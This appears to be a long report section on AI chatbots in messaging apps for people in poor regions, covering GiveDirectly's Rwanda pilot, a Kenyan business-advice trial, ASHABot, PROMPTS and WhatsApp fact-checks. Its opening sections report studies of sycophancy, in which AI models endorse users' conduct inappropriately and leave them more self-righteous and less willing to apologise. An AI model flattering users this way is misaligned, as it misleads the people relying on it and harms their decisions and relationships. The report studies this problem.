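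They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight turns, and were randomly assigned either a sycophantic version or a non-sycophantic one.

People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been. They were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its responses higher, trusted the model more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. The effects were larger in the experiments with imagined conflicts, where participants had less to lose by changing their minds.

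People trusted replies less when told they came from an AI rather than a human, but sycophancy affected their judgement just as much. This suggests that general warnings, such as Meta's notice that its assistant may be inaccurate, may do little to protect users from sycophancy.

The experiments compared endorsing replies with disapproving ones and had no neutral reply, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Criticism rather than flattery may therefore explain some of the difference. All the participants were in the United States and fluent in English, and Cheng and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to places with different social norms.

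The price of data also matters much less for this kind of question than for one about a medicine dose, because the mother can't look up online whether she was unfair to her sister. A friend who knows them both might be able to tell her, and a WhatsApp bundle covers a message to that friend. But a flattering answer from the assistant may make her feel she doesn't need to ask.

### Newer models and other languages

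Some newer models rarely agree inappropriately, at least in tests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 3,298 messages designed to invite inappropriate agreement to 14 models, from GPT-4o to Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.2. The rate ranged from 0.18 per cent to 47.88 per cent, with Claude models among the lowest. An automated judge, which had matched human labels about 92 per cent of the time, scored the answers. Because the messages were meant to provoke sycophancy, these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

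Differences this large make the choice of assistant very important, but people on messaging bundles have lost most of their options. The test included two of Meta's Llama models, but it is unconfirmed whether either still answers questions in WhatsApp.

On average, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, but with only 14.0 per cent from those who seemed open to it. Adding "tell me if I'm wrong" might therefore be a cheap safeguard, although the researchers compared different messages and didn't test that phrase.

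Giving a model a short profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Agreement rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Long conversations that revealed something about the user raised it by only about 2 points. An assistant that remembers its users could therefore become more sycophantic towards them over time. However, the profiles were synthetic and placed where they would have the most influence.

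It is unconfirmed whether the same rates hold in Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi or Swahili, or whether anyone has measured sycophancy among people who use assistants in messaging apps. The analysis by Shapira and colleagues gives one reason to expect more sycophancy in languages that a model handles poorly. Training on approval has almost no effect where a model is already very likely to answer correctly whatever the user believes, and more effect where its answers are less consistent. A model that is less reliable in Hausa than in English would give inconsistent answers more often in Hausa. But the Community Alignment ratings suggest that people's preferences also differ between countries, and those differences could reduce sycophancy instead.

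### The case for a friendly assistant

A friendly assistant may do more good than a curt one if it gets people to ask more questions. A teenager who is too embarrassed to ask a nurse about contraception may ask a chatbot that seems kind. Keeping users is also a problem, as teachers' declining use of theTeacher.AI showed.

Suppose people ask a curt assistant 100 questions and it gets 90 right, while they ask a warm one 150 and it gets 123 right (82 per cent). The warm assistant gives 33 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. If the extra questions would otherwise have gone unanswered, it does more good overall as long as the harm from a wrong answer is less than about twice the benefit of a right one. This is likely to be true for homework, but much less likely for medicine doses.

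There is little evidence yet that warmth has this effect. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, American participants were more inclined to return to an assistant that had endorsed them, but a friendly, human-like tone made no significant difference. However, they were judging one reply about an imagined conflict, and a person who is ashamed of a question may care more about tone.

The same result suggests that a friendly tone does less harm than endorsement, since tone also had no significant effect on how right people thought they were. An assistant could tell the mother she was wise to ask first, and then tell her the dose she has in mind is too high. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on warm but honest disagreement of this kind, such as the responses of skilled therapists. It is not yet known whether that would keep a model both warm and accurate.

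## Unrestricted advice by WhatsApp: cash recipients in Rwanda and small businesses in Kenya

Many people who ask an AI assistant about a sick child or a struggling shop have no professional nearby to ask. The charity GiveDirectly gave such people in rural Rwanda a chatbot and learned a lot about what they asked, but not whether the answers helped. A randomised trial with small businesses in Kenya measured results, and the weaker businesses did worse with AI advice than without it.

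### Questions from cash recipients in Rwanda

GiveDirectly gives money to people in extreme poverty and lets them decide how to spend it. In rural Rwanda, the usual amount is a single payment of about US$1,000. *The robots work at night* (GiveDirectly, 2026) describes offering recipients a ChatGPT-powered chatbot in WhatsApp, with almost no limits on what they could ask. GiveDirectly expected questions about spending plans, business ideas and its own programme. Recipients asked those, but they also asked about market prices, quarrels with a husband or wife, and why a child coughs at night, and one asked the chatbot, "Who are you that you answer me?"

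The logs contain 21,169 interactions from 832 people between November 2025 and April 2026, or about one a week each. Some were only menu taps, so people asked fewer questions than that. GiveDirectly says in its forum post *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* that it offered the chatbot to 832 people, but it would be odd if everyone offered it had tried it. The number offered it was probably higher, in which case the take-up is unknown. GiveDirectly hasn't published how many questions were about health, the largest subject among WaLLM's users.

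Use peaked at 11 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m. Clinics and offices are closed by 9 p.m., but "the robots work at night," as one recipient told a focus group. The two daytime peaks suggest that many people also preferred the chatbot, or found it easier to reach, while those places were open.

The pilot ran for three months after Meta's ban on other companies' general-purpose assistants took effect in January. The reason the chatbot could stay is unconfirmed, but Meta may have seen it as a charity's service to its own recipients.

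### Language, voice notes and village markets

GiveDirectly found three main faults in the chatbot. Its Kinyarwanda was inconsistent, which GiveDirectly says is a general problem for AI models in African languages. Voice notes, which people who read little rely on, were slow and often failed. The chatbot also had much more information about Kigali, the capital, than about the villages where recipients live. A woman who asks where to sell her fruit needs help with distant markets, but she may notice a wrong answer only if it is about her own.

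The charity later brought in a second supplier, Proto, for comparison. Proto (2026) says it trains its voice models on real local speech, but neither Proto nor the charity has published a comparison of error rates.

Few recipients had another assistant to use. When a reader of the forum post asked why people didn't use free commercial chatbots, GiveDirectly replied that many had no smartphone before the pilot, that digital literacy was low, and that the free products handled few local languages, especially in voice notes. Someone new to smartphones and the web would find it hard to check an answer online, even with free data.

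### Safeguards and results so far

On dangerous topics, the chatbot has instructions to say only that the person should phone GiveDirectly's call centre. Staff there also monitor conversations for signs of danger, such as self-harm or abuse, and can contact the recipient directly. This is much more useful than a bare "I don't know", because the person has someone to turn to when the chatbot doesn't answer. But GiveDirectly doesn't give a full list of the topics, so it is unclear whether a child's cough is on it. It is also unclear whether anyone answers the phone at nine in the evening.

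Monitoring also makes the chatbot less private. GiveDirectly says people confide in the chatbot partly because it isn't human and won't judge them. The charity tells recipients when they enrol that staff may review their conversations, and it anonymises the messages before analysing them.

The pilot measured how people used the chatbot but not whether it improved their outcomes. Many people in focus groups wished they'd had it earlier, but they could have said that even if its advice was poor. GiveDirectly also describes Latifah, a farmer who invested $300 and said her weekly profit rose from $5 to $30. One forum reader thought $30 a week was close to impossible for a subsistence farm, and GiveDirectly confirmed that the figure was self-reported. Even if the figure is right, the $300 investment alone could explain the rise.

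GiveDirectly is now comparing different standing instructions for the chatbot. It plans to compare cash alone with cash plus the chatbot next, and says it won't expand the service unless people's economic results improve. It has also launched a similar pilot in Malawi, but no results seem to be public yet.

An earlier trial in Malawi gives some reason for caution. IDinsight's *Endline report on impacts of a parental engagement SMS intervention* describes sending text messages about education and parenting to a randomly chosen half of 2,095 GiveDirectly recipients. The messages had no effect on any of the measures chosen in advance. A chatbot may well do better, since it answers questions people have asked.

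### A business adviser for 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of an AI adviser in WhatsApp with 640 small business owners in Kenya. The trial ran from May to November 2023 and used GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March and which is far behind current models.

The researchers recruited owners through Facebook advertisements and surveyed them three times before randomly dividing them into two groups. They gave the assistant to one group of 322 and sent the other group, of 318, links to training guides from the International Labour Organization. Earlier research had found that such guides rarely change anything, and only one person in the trial mentioned them when describing changes to a business. The trial therefore comes close to comparing AI advice with no new advice.

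This chatbot discussed only business, unlike GiveDirectly's. It answered each question with three to five numbered suggestions, and the owner could type a number to learn more about one. Otis and colleagues warned owners that the advice might be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about what to follow.

Average monthly profit among owners with the assistant rose by 37 per cent, from 19,010 shillings before the trial to 25,987 (about US$170) afterwards. Profits in the control group rose by 28 per cent, from 20,097 to 25,699 shillings, and chance could easily explain the difference between the two increases.

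The latest version of the paper, published in Management Science as *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, also finds no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. But businesses in the weaker-performing half before the trial did nearly 10 per cent worse because of the assistant, while those in the stronger half may have done over 15 per cent better. The evidence for the loss is stronger, with a *p*-value of 0.02 against 0.09 for the gain, after correction for testing several effects at once.

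The owners reported all the figures themselves, and the last survey came less than three months after they got the assistant. An advertisement or a discount costs money straight away and may bring in regular customers only later, so some of the loss could be temporary.

### Questions, advice and choices

In a February 2024 version of the paper, Otis and colleagues thought the weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder tasks. They later abandoned that explanation. The 2024 working paper describes a program trained to tell from an owner's questions whether the business was weak or strong. It was right 49 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. It did equally badly when given the assistant's answers.

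The table compares the two halves using the appendix to the latest version. The shares in the last two rows come from owners' descriptions of changes they made, adjusted for how much they wrote.

| | Weaker businesses | Stronger businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to the assistant (median) | 9 | 8 |
| Words per question | 13.4 | 14.5 |
| Pieces of advice received (median) | 15 | 15 |
| Mention discounts or advertising, without the assistant | 41% | 55% |
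| Mention discounts or advertising, with the assistant | 53% | 50% |

The data best support the explanation that weaker and stronger owners acted on different advice. With the assistant, weaker owners turned more often to discounts and advertising, while stronger owners more often described changes specific to their business. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives the examples of a cybercafé owner who began renting out gaming accessories and a car-wash owner who sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

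However, discounts and advertising can't be bad for every business. Without the assistant, stronger owners mentioned them more often than weaker ones. The assistant led weaker owners to mention them about as often as their more successful competitors, but the weaker owners still lost money. A shop with a healthy margin can afford to cut its prices, but one that barely covers its costs may then lose money on every sale.

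The researchers also argue that the stronger owners had better judgement about which advice to follow. This is plausible, but the trial didn't measure judgement. Someone who picked at random from suggestions that were harmless on average would break even. The weaker owners lost a tenth, so they must either have picked worse than at random or have run businesses that the same suggestions harmed more. They may also have lacked the money for anything better, since a price cut, unlike gaming accessories, needs no cash up front. The analysis of choices was also exploratory, and the survey questions the researchers had planned in advance to explain the results showed no consistent pattern.

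Otis and colleagues reproduce two conversations that show what better judgement might look like. A milk seller from the weaker half asked what else to sell, chose "dairy products" by typing its number, and later reported that yoghurt hadn't worked. The assistant's next ideas included cheese making and workshops on making yoghurt at home. A stall owner from the stronger half, who sold fast food beside a minibus terminus, objected that unusual dishes would raise prices for customers on low incomes, and that passengers passing through were a poor source of feedback. The assistant then suggested cheaper ingredients and asking regular customers instead. The owner tried a special menu and called the returns "quite fair".

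Arguing with the assistant cost the stall owner nothing extra, and it was a much better check than asking "are you sure?" because it gave the assistant facts it didn't have. But it only works for people who know enough to object. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, describes a partner in a supplies firm who was delighted with how much AI had added to a proposal in a field where the firm had no deep experience. The partner may have been right about the proposal, but would have had trouble judging it without that experience. In the same study, a trainer in the power sector warned against using AI outside one's own expertise.

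Experience with chatbots didn't make a clear difference. About 36 per cent of owners in the trial used ChatGPT at least weekly, according to the appendix, and the assistant's effect on them was not detectably different. (The researchers' article says 80 per cent had never used any generative AI, which is incompatible with that figure.)

### Poultry farming as a quick profit

One of the Rwandan recipients asked, "What business has quick profits?" A reader of GiveDirectly's forum post put the question to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Its first suggestion was poultry farming, with a starting cost of 1 to 2.5 million Rwandan francs (roughly US$700 to US$1,700) and returns in two to three months if well managed. The reply from GiveDirectly's own chatbot is unconfirmed.

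The reader thought this might be a decent idea in many villages but a huge liability without disease treatment, proper housing and protection from theft. At the middle of that range, a recipient would have to spend the whole $1,000 and borrow more, and disease could kill most of the flock within days.

Poultry farming was also the third most common suggestion in the Kenyan trial, where it came up 42 times. The advice worked very well for one owner in the stronger half, who already sold chicks. This owner bought better chicks that the assistant had recommended and raised the price from 150 shillings each to between 250 and 300. The owner also started selling feed and vaccinating other farmers' chicks. Someone who had never kept hens could have lost everything by following the same advice.

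General data would do little to help a recipient check this suggestion. She could confirm online that people make money from eggs, but not that anyone nearby sells vaccine or that the local market needs more eggs. A neighbour who keeps hens can answer both questions for free. The recipient could also buy five hens before buying fifty, to limit her loss if the advice is wrong.

Another risk is that many people in one area will receive cash and ask the same chatbot the same question. If 30 of them start selling eggs, the price will probably fall, and selling eggs will be bad advice for the thirtieth person even though it was good for the first. Otis and colleagues similarly suggest that wide use of AI could make businesses more alike and lower prices and profits.

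### When a nurse or a lawyer is hours away

The best argument for these chatbots is that people would often have no adviser without them. GiveDirectly points out that people in rural Rwanda may have to travel for hours to reach a health worker, free legal help or a business coach, if there is one. Devex's *The AI apps helping the world's low-income farmers work smarter* describes a farmer in Malawi, Christina Matsenga, whose goat had stopped eating. The nearest government adviser was 25 miles away. A local support agent photographed the goat and sent the pictures to Ulangizi, a WhatsApp chatbot, which replied within seconds in Chichewa.

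Some problems are also hard to discuss with someone nearby. A woman in a small village may not want to tell a neighbour about trouble in her marriage. She can think it through with a chatbot, but it has only her side of the story, and the American experiments on quarrels suggest that one that readily agrees with her could leave her less willing to make peace.

Another reader of the forum post asked whether recipients would prefer the money, and suspected that a month or two of an AI engineer's pay would buy years of work from a Rwandan call centre. Development may well cost that much, but running the assistant costs far less. David Holtz, a researcher in the Kenyan trial, told Columbia Business School that the assistant cost only a few dollars per participant once built. At $5, it would cost half a per cent of a $1,000 transfer, so giving people the cash instead would make little difference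 to them. The larger risk is that bad advice leads someone to waste the $1,000.

The Kenyan trial is direct evidence that some advice isn't always better than none. The weaker owners had little access to coaching, yet on average they would have done better without the assistant. The result doesn't show that a parent should ignore a chatbot at night, because carrying on as before is fairly safe for most shops but can be terrible for a child with pneumonia.

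A chatbot can improve or worsen the decisions that parents without a nurse would make on their own. Suppose 100 parents have a coughing child at night, five of the children need urgent care, and three of those five would get it without a chatbot because their parents are worried enough to set out. If the parents follow a chatbot that recognises four of the five cases, one more child gets care. If it recognises only two, one fewer does. Nobody has published figures like these for GiveDirectly's chatbot, and its uneven Kinyarwanda makes it risky to rely on figures from tests in English.

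A chatbot can also work alongside a person who knows less than a nurse but can see the patient. Matsenga had no smartphone, so an agent read Ulangizi's reply aloud. The agent was standing beside the goat and could have noticed if the advice made no sense. Holtz said there was some evidence that human coaches can supply the judgement that weaker business owners lack.

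## ASHABot in India: a health chatbot backed by nurse-midwives

ASHABot is a WhatsApp chatbot that village health workers in the Indian state of Rajasthan consult while looking after patients. When it finds no answer in its medical material, it forwards the question to nurse-midwives. A service like this could check answers at its own expense, so that its users don't have to pay to do so. But in a 2024 field study, the nurse-midwives' answers rarely reached the health workers, and nobody reviewed the chatbot's own answers before they were sent.

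### Health workers with a month's training

Nearly a million women in India work as Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), each in a community of about 1,000 people. They visit pregnant women, monitor newborns and advise on vaccines and contraception. The government gives them three to four weeks of initial training and pays them by the task. Their supervisors, auxiliary nurse-midwives (ANMs), have regular jobs and 18 months of training.

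In Salumbar, the district where the study took place, an ASHA visits about ten households a day but typically meets her ANM only once a week. One or two ANMs serve four or five villages, so they are hard to reach between meetings. Some ASHAs also keep questions to themselves because they have been scolded for not knowing the basics, or because they would have to ask a male doctor about vaginal discharge.

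*ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2025) is the first account of the system. The research team included staff from Microsoft Research and Khushi Baby, the Indian health charity that runs the chatbot, so they were evaluating their own work.

### From the question to the answer

An ASHA can type a question, record it, or tap a follow-up question the chatbot suggests. The system turns speech into text, translates the Hindi into English and searches government guidelines and ASHA handbooks that doctors have vetted. GPT-4 then uses the passages from that search to write an answer, which she gets almost at once.

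If the passages contain no answer, the chatbot replies that it doesn't know and sends the question to several ANMs, who can answer by text or voice. Once three have sent relevant replies, a language model picks the most common answer and passes it on without naming the ANMs. If there is a tie, the question goes to more ANMs. Doctors on the team approve additions to the vetted material based on these replies, so the chatbot can answer the same question itself next time.

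Asking three ANMs makes sense because each has limited training. If each were right four times in five and their errors were independent, a majority of three would be right about nine times in ten. But two neighbouring ANMs often researched questions together and answered on each other's phones, so some of the votes weren't independent.

ASHABot's software came from a chatbot for cataract patients, where an expert verified every answer. ASHABot's designers dropped that step because ANMs are busy. If the software can base an answer on its material, it therefore sends that answer to the ASHA without review, even if the answer is wrong.

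In a pilot, Khushi Baby's field workers asked 374 questions and judged 273 of the replies accurate and complete, 17 accurate but incomplete, and nine inaccurate. The other 75 replies were "I don't know". The final design would have forwarded those 75 questions to auxiliary nurse midwives, but not the nine that the chatbot answered wrongly. Three of the nine errors came from discrepancies in the government-approved documents, such as inconsistent doses, which the team then corrected.

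Nine errors in 299 answers is a rate of 3 per cent. Two doctors who marked samples of answers gave average accuracy scores of 94 and 85 per cent. The marks vary too little for each answer to have been scored as simply right or wrong, so the lower score probably doesn't mean that 15 answers in 100 were wrong.

### Nineteen answers in 107 days

The team gave ASHABot to 20 ASHAs and 15 ANMs from May to August 2024, after about 15 minutes of training that included a warning about errors. Khushi Baby was already paying for their mobile data as part of another project, and India bans charging different data prices for different apps, so the study can't show how the price of data affects answer checking.

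The ASHAs sent 1,761 messages, and the system counted 1,612 of them as clinical questions. They asked about pregnancy, jaundice in newborns, contraceptive injections and acidity, and also about child marriage and what to do when a husband and wife fight. Fifty-nine per cent of the messages were taps on suggested follow-up questions. One ASHA sent 555 messages, nearly a third of the total, and two sent none, so the averages don't describe a typical user well.

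The chatbot could not answer 264 of the clinical questions, or 16 per cent. It sent the ANMs 6,915 requests for help, about four a day for each of them. They agreed to 1,491 and sent 788 messages. Only 19 questions received enough replies for a combined answer, about one for every 41 messages the ANMs sent. These answers took 59 hours on average, and by then the ASHA had usually found an answer elsewhere.

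ASHAs would have received more answers if one ANM's reply had been enough, but individual replies still took 31 hours on average. ASHAs liked being able to ask questions at night, but ANMs sent no replies after 5 p.m., so a faster service would need someone on duty then.

The ANMs were not paid for this work. Some found the questions too basic, and one called them "silly". Others ignored questions because they feared that a wrong answer, or admitting they didn't know, would count against them. Some questions were impossible to answer. One question about a dose left out whether the patient was the mother or the newborn, and the system gave the ANM no way to ask. Speech recognition errors made the work harder. In one question, BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine, became "BCC", and the ANM thought it was a vaccine she had never heard of.

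ASHABot had some benefits for ANMs too. One consulted a hospital doctor about eye donation so that she could reply, and another said the chatbot cut the time she spent on YouTube.

### Trust after a few good answers

At first, ASHAs tested the chatbot with questions they could already answer, and when unsure they compared its replies with handbooks, websites, ANMs or doctors. As the replies proved accurate, they checked less often and began to pass answers directly to patients. This is a reasonable way to learn how reliable a source is, but it works best for common questions, because a few dozen correct answers about diet are weak evidence that the chatbot will be right about an unusual drug dose.

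ASHAs trusted the chatbot more because it admitted when it didn't know something and because its welcome messages named the state health ministry as a partner. One ASHA said that "whatever the government says is correct". When the chatbot and an ANM disagreed, ASHAs tended to believe the chatbot.

Ramjee and colleagues interviewed 18 ASHAs, all active users, and heard of only two answers that conflicted with what an ASHA already believed. The same woman reported both, and the chatbot was right both times. In one case it recommended taking iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach. She checked with her ANM, who wrongly told her to stick with evenings, after food.

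No ASHA reported catching an error, though the chatbot probably made some. It answered about 1,350 clinical questions itself. At the pilot's error rate, about 40 of those answers would have been wrong, or 27 if the corrected documents caused no more mistakes. Staff monitored the conversations and may have caught some of the errors. The chatbot sometimes asked whether an answer was helpful, and nearly 96 per cent of the replies were "yes", but as with ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, approval doesn't show that an answer was right.

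During a crowded clinic session, one ASHA accidentally gave two babies each other's vaccines. ASHABot told her that she could give the missed vaccines the following month. She was relieved, and said she would otherwise have visited the babies' homes repeatedly to make sure they were well. The advice may have been sound, but because the chatbot had an answer, it was designed not to send her question to an ANM, and she had less reason to visit. Another ASHA, who feared that she had given infants too much iron syrup, was told "I don't know" by the chatbot and asked a community health officer, who reassured her.

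### ASHABot since the study

The service has grown but still reaches only a tiny share of ASHAs. Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India’s frontline health workers*, published after the trial, reports 869 ASHAs and more than 24,000 messages, all in Udaipur, one of Rajasthan's 50 districts. That is an average of 28 messages per ASHA, compared with 88 in the study. Microsoft also says nurses' answers come back "within hours". The study measured more than two days, so either replies have become much faster or Microsoft is describing the aim.

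It is unclear whether ASHABot is still running. In early December 2026, Khushi Baby's homepage listed three newer AI projects, including an automated call centre that passes difficult cases to people, but not ASHABot. No later study of ASHABot's accuracy or effect on patients seems to be public.

### PROMPTS and its paid nurses

Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit, runs a much larger service called PROMPTS for pregnant women and new mothers. It uses free SMS, so it works on a basic phone without data. According to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026), the service began by sending appointment reminders, and mothers started writing back. They now send 15,000 questions a day. Williams (2026) reported in *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers* that the service had reached 4.4 million mothers in four African countries by November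 2026.

Software sorts each message by subject and urgency. It flags about 7 per cent as possibly urgent and sends them straight to a nurse, who can read the woman's earlier questions and phone her. Staff answer high-priority messages within a minute, according to *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025).

| | ASHABot in the 2024 study | PROMPTS |
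|---|---|---|
| What sends a question to a person | No answer in the vetted material | Possible danger, or a question the model can't confidently answer |
| Who replies | 15 ANMs, unpaid, between other duties | 18 employed nurses, day and night |
| Time to a human reply | 59 hours on average for a combined answer | Within a minute for high-priority cases |

Even with paid staff, the human share of the work has shrunk as the service has grown. When PROMPTS handled about 5,000 questions a day, Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, wrote that staff reviewed every suggested reply before it went out. Hamilton reports in *AI Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa* that by 2025 the software was answering about 70 per cent of 10,000 to 12,000 daily questions on its own, leaving the rest to about a dozen nurses. That is about 3,300 questions a day, or 275 for each nurse when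 all of them are working.

In 2024 Jacaranda noticed that a small group of mothers had each sent more than 100 questions in six months. Many were resending the same question because the human helpdesk was slow. Williams reports that Jacaranda retrained the model to answer questions on more subjects itself, and waiting times fell. Fewer of the answers then came from a person.

The trial by Vatsa and colleagues followed 6,139 pregnant women at 40 Kenyan health facilities in 2021 and 2022. Half of the facilities invited women to join PROMPTS, and women at those facilities did slightly better on knowledge, preparation for birth, routine care, newborn care and the content of care after birth. The gains were between 0.06 and 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average woman up two to four places in a ranking of 100. The trial found no clear effect on whether women sought care for danger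 signs, which is where a quick handover to a nurse should help most, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a gain as large as the others. The trial tested the reminders, the information and the helpdesk together, and Jacaranda has since changed the software.

### Urgent messages that look routine

A nurse can help quickly only if the software recognises that a message is urgent. Jacaranda's technology director told Hamilton that the model classifies the type and urgency of questions with 90 to 93 per cent accuracy. That figure doesn't measure how many urgent messages the model misses. If 7 per cent of messages are urgent, a program that labelled every message routine would be right about urgency 93 per cent of the time. AI4D's *Revolutionizing Maternal Healthcare with AI* reports that 90 per cent of the high-risk cases PROMPTS flags get timely hospital care, but this leaves out the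 cases PROMPTS doesn't flag.

In Fast Forward's *Sathy Rajasekharan is Transforming Maternal Healthcare With AI*, Jacaranda gives the example of a Kenyan mother who writes "my baby is not playing" to say that her baby has stopped moving in the womb. An AI without local training often misreads this as a question about a newborn's development.

IDRC's *Scaling up health-care access for pregnant women and mothers using artificial intelligence* describes how Veronica Kavindu had headaches, swollen legs and abdominal cramps in the last months of pregnancy. The PROMPTS service advised her to drink more water, raise her legs and go to a health centre if she started bleeding. IDRC, a Canadian research funder that supports the project, presents this as a success, and Kavindu put her symptoms down to dehydration. But headaches and swelling can also be signs of pre-eclampsia, which can kill the mother,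 so they call for a blood pressure check well before any bleeding. Someone from the service later phoned her to ask how she was.

Better evidence would come from reviewing every conversation over a set period, including those the software treated as routine. Clinicians at Included Health, an American company, did this for seven weeks with the company's own assistant. They found 96 per cent of the answers accurate, but the software had sorted only 80 per cent of the questions appropriately. It failed to flag 1.7 per cent of high-risk cases, although the company says its replies still directed those people to suitable care. The company was reporting on its own product, and the rate of missed cases could be much higher for text messages that mix Swahili and English. No comparable figure for PROMPTS seems to be public. General-purpose assistants also seem to miss emergencies. Mount Sinai's *Research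 Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, failed to direct users to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases.

### Checking once for many users

A provider can often check an answer more cheaply than its users can, because it needs to check a common question only once. If a check costs the provider *K*, costs each user *c*, and *n* users ask the same question, the provider's check is cheaper whenever

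*K* < *nc*

Suppose a doctor spends half an hour confirming the schedule for a contraceptive tablet whose dose changes from week to week. If 200 ASHAs would each have spent ten minutes looking it up, the doctor saves them about 33 hours in total. This is a good argument for ASHABot's vetted material, which worked far better than its panel of ANMs. It doesn't apply to a question about one particular baby, because the answer would be used only once.

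Paying people to be available for those questions can still be affordable. Jacaranda puts the cost of PROMPTS at about $2.50 per mother over the whole time she uses it, according to Williams. The mother in Colombia would spend more than that on two of the COP 6,000 packages she must buy to open a web page.

Reviewing every answer for India's ASHAs would be possible but would take a large staff. In the study, each ASHA asked about 0.75 clinical questions a day, so a million of them would ask 750,000. A nurse who spent two minutes on each answer could review 180 in six hours, so reviewing them all would take about 4,200 nurses a day. Handling only the 16 per cent of questions that the chatbot can't answer would take about 700 nurses at the same speed. But these questions take longer, and getting three replies to each would triple the number of nurses.

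A provider could also choose what to review by how much harm an error would do. PROMPTS already does this with danger signs, and *MATRI* (2026) similarly requires a WhatsApp assistant for pregnant women in India to direct anyone who reports high-risk symptoms towards care. ASHABot could send questions about doses and vaccination mistakes to a nurse on duty, even when it has an answer, and leave questions about lentils and eggs to the software. A nurse would then have seen the question about the two babies who got each other's vaccines.

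## Fact-checks sent through WhatsApp in Zimbabwe and South Africa

A fact-checking organisation can investigate a rumour once and send its verdict to thousands of people through WhatsApp, so readers on a messaging bundle don't have to open a web page. Researchers tested this in Zimbabwe in 2020 and later in South Africa, for six months at a time. The messages improved people's knowledge in both countries, but in South Africa they didn't lead people to check more claims themselves. WhatsApp users can also ask Meta AI about a rumour, which is faster but less reliable in many languages.

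### Two messages about Covid-19

Mobile data is expensive in Zimbabwe, and WhatsApp carries close to half of the country's internet traffic. When the government imposed a lockdown in early 2020, false cures were already spreading through the app. In *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp*, Bowles, Larreguy and Liu (2020) found that 30 per cent of the people they surveyed believed drinking hot water would cure Covid-19, and 25 per cent believed inhaling steam would.

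The researchers worked with Kubatana, a Zimbabwean civil society organisation that sends a newsletter to about 27,000 WhatsApp subscribers. Kubatana sent one extra message a week for two weeks, in English, Shona and Ndebele. The first explained how the virus spreads and why people should keep their distance, and the second debunked fake cures. Each week, each of Kubatana's 133 broadcast lists was randomly assigned to get the message on Monday or Saturday. Everyone received a short survey on Thursday, when only the Monday group had been sent the message.

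People in the Monday group scored about 7 percentage points higher on the survey's factual questions, a 12 per cent improvement, which implies a rise from roughly 58 to 65 per cent correct. They could have scrolled back to find the answers, although Kubatana sent its newsletter in between to make that less likely.

Measuring behaviour was harder, because few people will admit to breaking a lockdown. The researchers therefore used a list experiment. Some respondents saw a list of four harmless activities, and others saw the same four plus visiting friends or family outside the home. Both reported how many of the activities they had done in the past three days, but not which ones. In the Saturday group, the average count was 0.37 higher for the longer list, which implies that about 37 per cent had made a visit. In the Monday group the figure was 7 per cent, so the message seems to have cut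 visits by 30 percentage points.

The 30-point fall is a very imprecise estimate. It comes from 868 replies divided among four combinations of message and question, and the published *p*-values imply that the true fall could be anywhere from a few points to more than 50. Bowles and colleagues also found similar effects in both weeks, which is surprising because the second message was about fake cures. That message may have reminded people to take the virus seriously, or the sample may have been too small to show a difference between the weeks.

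Only 2 per cent of subscribers answered the first survey and 1 per cent the second. All the subscribers had chosen to hear from Kubatana, so a message from a stranger would probably have less effect. It is also unknown whether the effects lasted even a week, because the comparison ended when the Saturday group got its message. Subscribers also showed early signs of fatigue. Replies halved in the second week, and four people unsubscribed, which was unusual for Kubatana.

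People could answer the survey in WhatsApp or on a website, and four times as many used WhatsApp. Bowles and colleagues had expected this because of the price of data. Replying in a chat that is already open is also easier, so price may not explain the whole difference.

### Six months of fact-checks from Africa Check

Three of the researchers then joined a larger trial in South Africa, which Bowles, Croke and colleagues (2024) describe in *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-checks*. The team recruited 8,947 adults through Facebook advertisements in 2020 and 2021. Every two weeks for six months, the fact-checking organisation Africa Check sent most of them three fact-checks by WhatsApp, mainly about false stories circulating on social media.

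The table lists each format and how many people saw that they had been assigned to it. The effects are in standard deviations and come from *Combating Misinformation using Fact-Checking via WhatsApp in South Africa*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials.

| Format | People | Telling true stories from false | Doubting conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence per fact-check, with a link | 781 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
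| Podcast of 4 to 6 minutes | 1,576 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Podcast of 6 to 8 minutes | 1,530 | No clear effect | +0.11 |
| Longer podcast with empathetic language | 1,547 | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| No fact-checks | 1,898 | Comparison group | Comparison group |

The final survey used news stories that Africa Check hadn't covered during the trial, such as a false claim that almost all workers in South Africa are foreign. One of the conspiracy theories was that Covid-19 vaccines were a way to implant microchips. People who received fact-checks became more doubtful of false stories without becoming more doubtful of true ones. Across all formats, the gain on the news stories was only 0.06 standard deviations, as small as the smallest gain in the PROMPTS trial.

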